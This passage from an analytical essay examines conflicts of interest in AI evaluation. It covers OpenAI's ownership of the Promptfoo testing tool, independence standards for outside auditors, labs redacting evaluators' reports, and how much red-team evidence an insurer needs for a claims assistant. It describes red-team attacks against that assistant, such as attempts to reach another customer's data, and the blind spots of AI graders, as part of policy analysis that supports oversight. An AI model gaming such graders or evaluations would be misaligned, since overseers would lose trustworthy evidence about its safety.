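OpenAI could run Promptfoo behind an organizational firewall, with staff who report to someone outside sales and whose pay doesn't depend on model revenue. It could also tie their bonuses to how closely the tool's verdicts match blind human checks, much as the Gujarat researchers paid auditors for accuracy.

The main drawback of a firewall would be that Promptfoo loses contact with OpenAI's researchers, and its founders gave that contact as a reason for selling. A one-way firewall could keep most of the benefit by letting researchers tell Promptfoo about known weaknesses while preventing customers' transcripts from reaching them. This would address data access better than motive, because the Indian rating agencies still rated their consulting clients leniently with firewalls in place. It also wouldn't change the grader's self-preference or blind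 spots.

### Outside assessors, and who appoints them

An outside assessor has no model to sell, so the provider's motive no longer shapes the verdict. If the assessor can test changes to both the prompt and the model, it can also show which of them caused a failure. Outside assessment is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses blame-shifting, but it depends on access that OpenAI may refuse. The grader's faults also remain if the assessor runs the same tool with the same default model.

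The insurer still chooses and pays this assessor, who may want to be hired again. Two American proposals would break this link between assessor and client for the makers of advanced models. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that these companies pay into a common fund started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently rest on companies' own tests or "company-selected vendors".

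A fund that the assessed companies controlled could recreate the problem it was meant to solve. An independent fund modelled on the Gujarat experiment might charge 400 insurers €25,000 each a year, raising €10 million. That would pay for 200 assessments a year at €40,000 each, enough to assess each insurer every two years, and 40 surprise re-checks at the same price, with €400,000 left for administration. These prices are only illustrative. Nobody seems to have tried such a scheme for AI applications, and setting up the body that assigns the assessors would probably be harder than raising the money.

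### Banning companies from selling both

Lawmakers could ban model providers from owning testing tools, as they ban auditors from keeping their audit clients' books. This would stop the provider's interests from influencing the tool and prevent its staff from seeing transcripts from rivals' customers. It would not change the insurer's own interest in passing the tests.

A ban would not address the choice of grader, because an independent Promptfoo could still use an OpenAI model as its default grader. A broad ban would also cover the evaluation tools in Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Some small companies would then test less, and testers would lose access to research on how the models work.

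Under a narrower rule, providers could still sell the tools, but nobody could treat a provider's evaluation of its own model as independent evidence for high-risk uses.

| Remedy | Motive | Self-preference | Shared blind spots | Blame-shifting | Data access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns readers, but may backfire | No | No | A little, if it lists what the test varied | Warns users | Almost none |
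| Choice of grader | Partly | Mostly, if users switch | A little | No | Partly | Minutes, and a risk of shopping |
| Open test code | Partly | No | No | Partly | Shows what leaves the network | Developers can train on the attacks |
| Human-labelled checks | Catches slanted verdicts, but not missing attacks | Yes | Yes, if people can see the failure | No | No | About 19 hours in the example |
| Panel of graders | Partly | Mostly | A little | No | Usually worse | Several graders, more false alarms |
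| Separate staff and pay | Partly | No | No | A little | Yes, if the wall covers transcripts | Less contact with researchers |
| Outside assessment | Provider's, but not the paying customer's | Only with an unrelated grader or people | Only with people | Yes, with access to the model | Depends on the contract | Fees and staff time |
| Assigned assessors, common fund | Provider's and customer's | As above | As above | As above | As above | A levy and a new institution |
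| Ban on selling both | Provider's only | No | No | Partly | Partly | Less testing, less inside knowledge |

An insurer that wants to treat both the motives and the grader's own faults has to combine remedies.

### What conflicts the outside assessors have

The most detailed independence proposals for AI assessors concern audits of the companies that train the most advanced models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify these companies' safety claims. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a cooling-off period for people moving between the industry and audit firms, in either direction, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them depend less on the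 companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own metrics instead of checking the company's. They describe four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't feasible yet. Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, insure AI risks or certify products, and could gain from more auditing.

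AEF-1, a standard and checklist published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to turn independence into specific conditions. The forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard requires that the company under test had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. It also covers whether staff on the evaluation work for that company or a direct competitor at the same time.

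In September the AI Evaluator Forum published further demands in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum wants any evaluator that works inside an AI company to have no other significant business with that company, take no payment that depends on the findings, and keep full editorial control. Several of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations.

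Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only work done at the same time as the evaluation, so it misses an evaluator who left the company last month or is waiting for a job offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties, and one he cites asks about the previous 48 months. He points to METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR doesn't appear to have hidden the job discussions. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover a job offer, but a checklist is meant to stop people from overlooking such conflicts.

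The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The EU's rules for notified bodies are stricter because they require independence from the provider's competitors. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators who soften a report to be invited back, and that donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

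Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among all three. He doesn't show that these ties changed any finding, and he presents the problem as one of structure and public trust. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted his second post. The Forum had already conceded in its letter that its conditions were not comprehensive and needed more work.

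Excluding everyone with industry ties would leave few auditors who know how these systems work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. He also worries that auditors who work inside a company will befriend its staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consulting firm, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors like Chiodo and consultants like Edwards may have a commercial interest in which model of auditing is adopted, though neither is defending the arrangement that the AI companies prefer.

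Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest if they sell other products. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines companies that sell training data to model makers and then rank the resulting models. In a simulation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for two such companies. Each wrote training answers for one model and later judged both models. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 51 per cent of comparisons, while Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained model in only 39 per cent. The paper suggests financial disclosure statements and separation between teams within a company, but neither would have closed this gap, because it did not come from a commercial motive.

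### Who decides what an assessor may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

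The companies disputed part of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

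The concern about secrets is reasonable, but the same information can reveal both a trade secret and a danger. For METR's next assessment, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and took no payment apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

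When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to hand over the full report. In her letter of 4 December, she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public can see what METR concluded and that Anthropic made large cuts, but has to trust METR on most of the work behind those conclusions.

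These disputes are about audits of whole laboratories, where the company under review holds nearly all the evidence. Evidence is easier to get when testing an application, because the insurer owns the assistant and its transcripts. It can show them to an assessor without asking OpenAI, after removing customers' personal details. It needs OpenAI's consent only to investigate deeper questions, such as whether a weakness comes from the model, and providers sometimes refuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, might not get new models to test.

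An assessor paid by an insurer has almost the same conflicts of interest as one paid by the laboratory. The insurer's contract should therefore let the assessor send the full report to the board and the supervisor, removing only personal data and security details and stating how much it removed. The assessor should disclose recent and prospective jobs with the insurer and OpenAI. A useful test for any such arrangement, from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), is whether the evaluators can publish, replicate and continue the work.

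### Enough evidence for a simple assistant

The insurer could start with an assistant that explains general policy terms, lists the documents a claim needs and gives opening hours. It can't open claims, approve payments or see customers' files, and when someone reports damage, it transfers them to a person. A mistake would usually cause annoyance or a wasted phone call.

For this use, Promptfoo with OpenAI's default grader would be acceptable, even if the assistant also runs on an OpenAI model. The insurer should record the owner, grader and threshold in its report. Someone from outside the product team should read every failure and 60 randomly chosen passes. Reading the 60 passes takes about five hours. If none of them is unsafe, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all the passes are false.

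Adding an unrelated grader would cost little. An outside assessor would probably cost more than it was worth, and the insurer shouldn't call the result independent.

### Enough evidence for an assistant that can pay claims

The full claims assistant reads files, approves small payments and decides whether a sagging ceiling needs urgent attention. Even if the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk, it could expose private data or leave someone in danger. The insurer shouldn't let the product team decide how serious those risks are. American insurance supervisors face the same question with NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, a draft questionnaire that lets each company define which of its AI systems are high-risk.

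Ordinary software can remove some of the danger before anyone runs a test, by restricting the lookup tool to the caller's own file and capping the payments. A program can check both limits without a grader, so OpenAI's conflict of interest can't affect the result.

For the rest, the insurer's risk committee, not the product team, should hire an outside assessor for a fixed fee. The assessor shouldn't sell repairs or have recent business with OpenAI. It should write the grading rules from the insurer's original policies, fix the pass mark in advance, and keep its attacks hidden until the test is over. OpenAI's staff can suggest attacks and disclose known weaknesses, but they shouldn't decide which answers pass.

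The assessor might send 300 varied attempts to reach another customer's data and 300 descriptions of urgent damage, in every language the insurer's customers commonly use. People would read all 600 answers, which would take about 50 hours and cost €5,000 at €100 an hour. If neither group produced a failure, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident that each failure rate was below about 1 per cent, provided that the test cases were genuinely different from one another. One failure among the 300 emergencies would raise the upper limit for that group to about 1.6 per cent. The insurer would then have to fix the fault and be tested on a new set, because passing the old one would show only that it had repaired a known case.

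A supervisor could reasonably rely on that report for the version tested. It couldn't rely on a 99 per cent score from Promptfoo's default grader, or on agreement among three graders, because neither would reveal errors that all the models had missed. The report would also need an expiry condition, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for audits of AI developers. If OpenAI retired the model or the insurer gave the assistant a new tool, the affected tests would have to run again before the assistant resumed paying claims.
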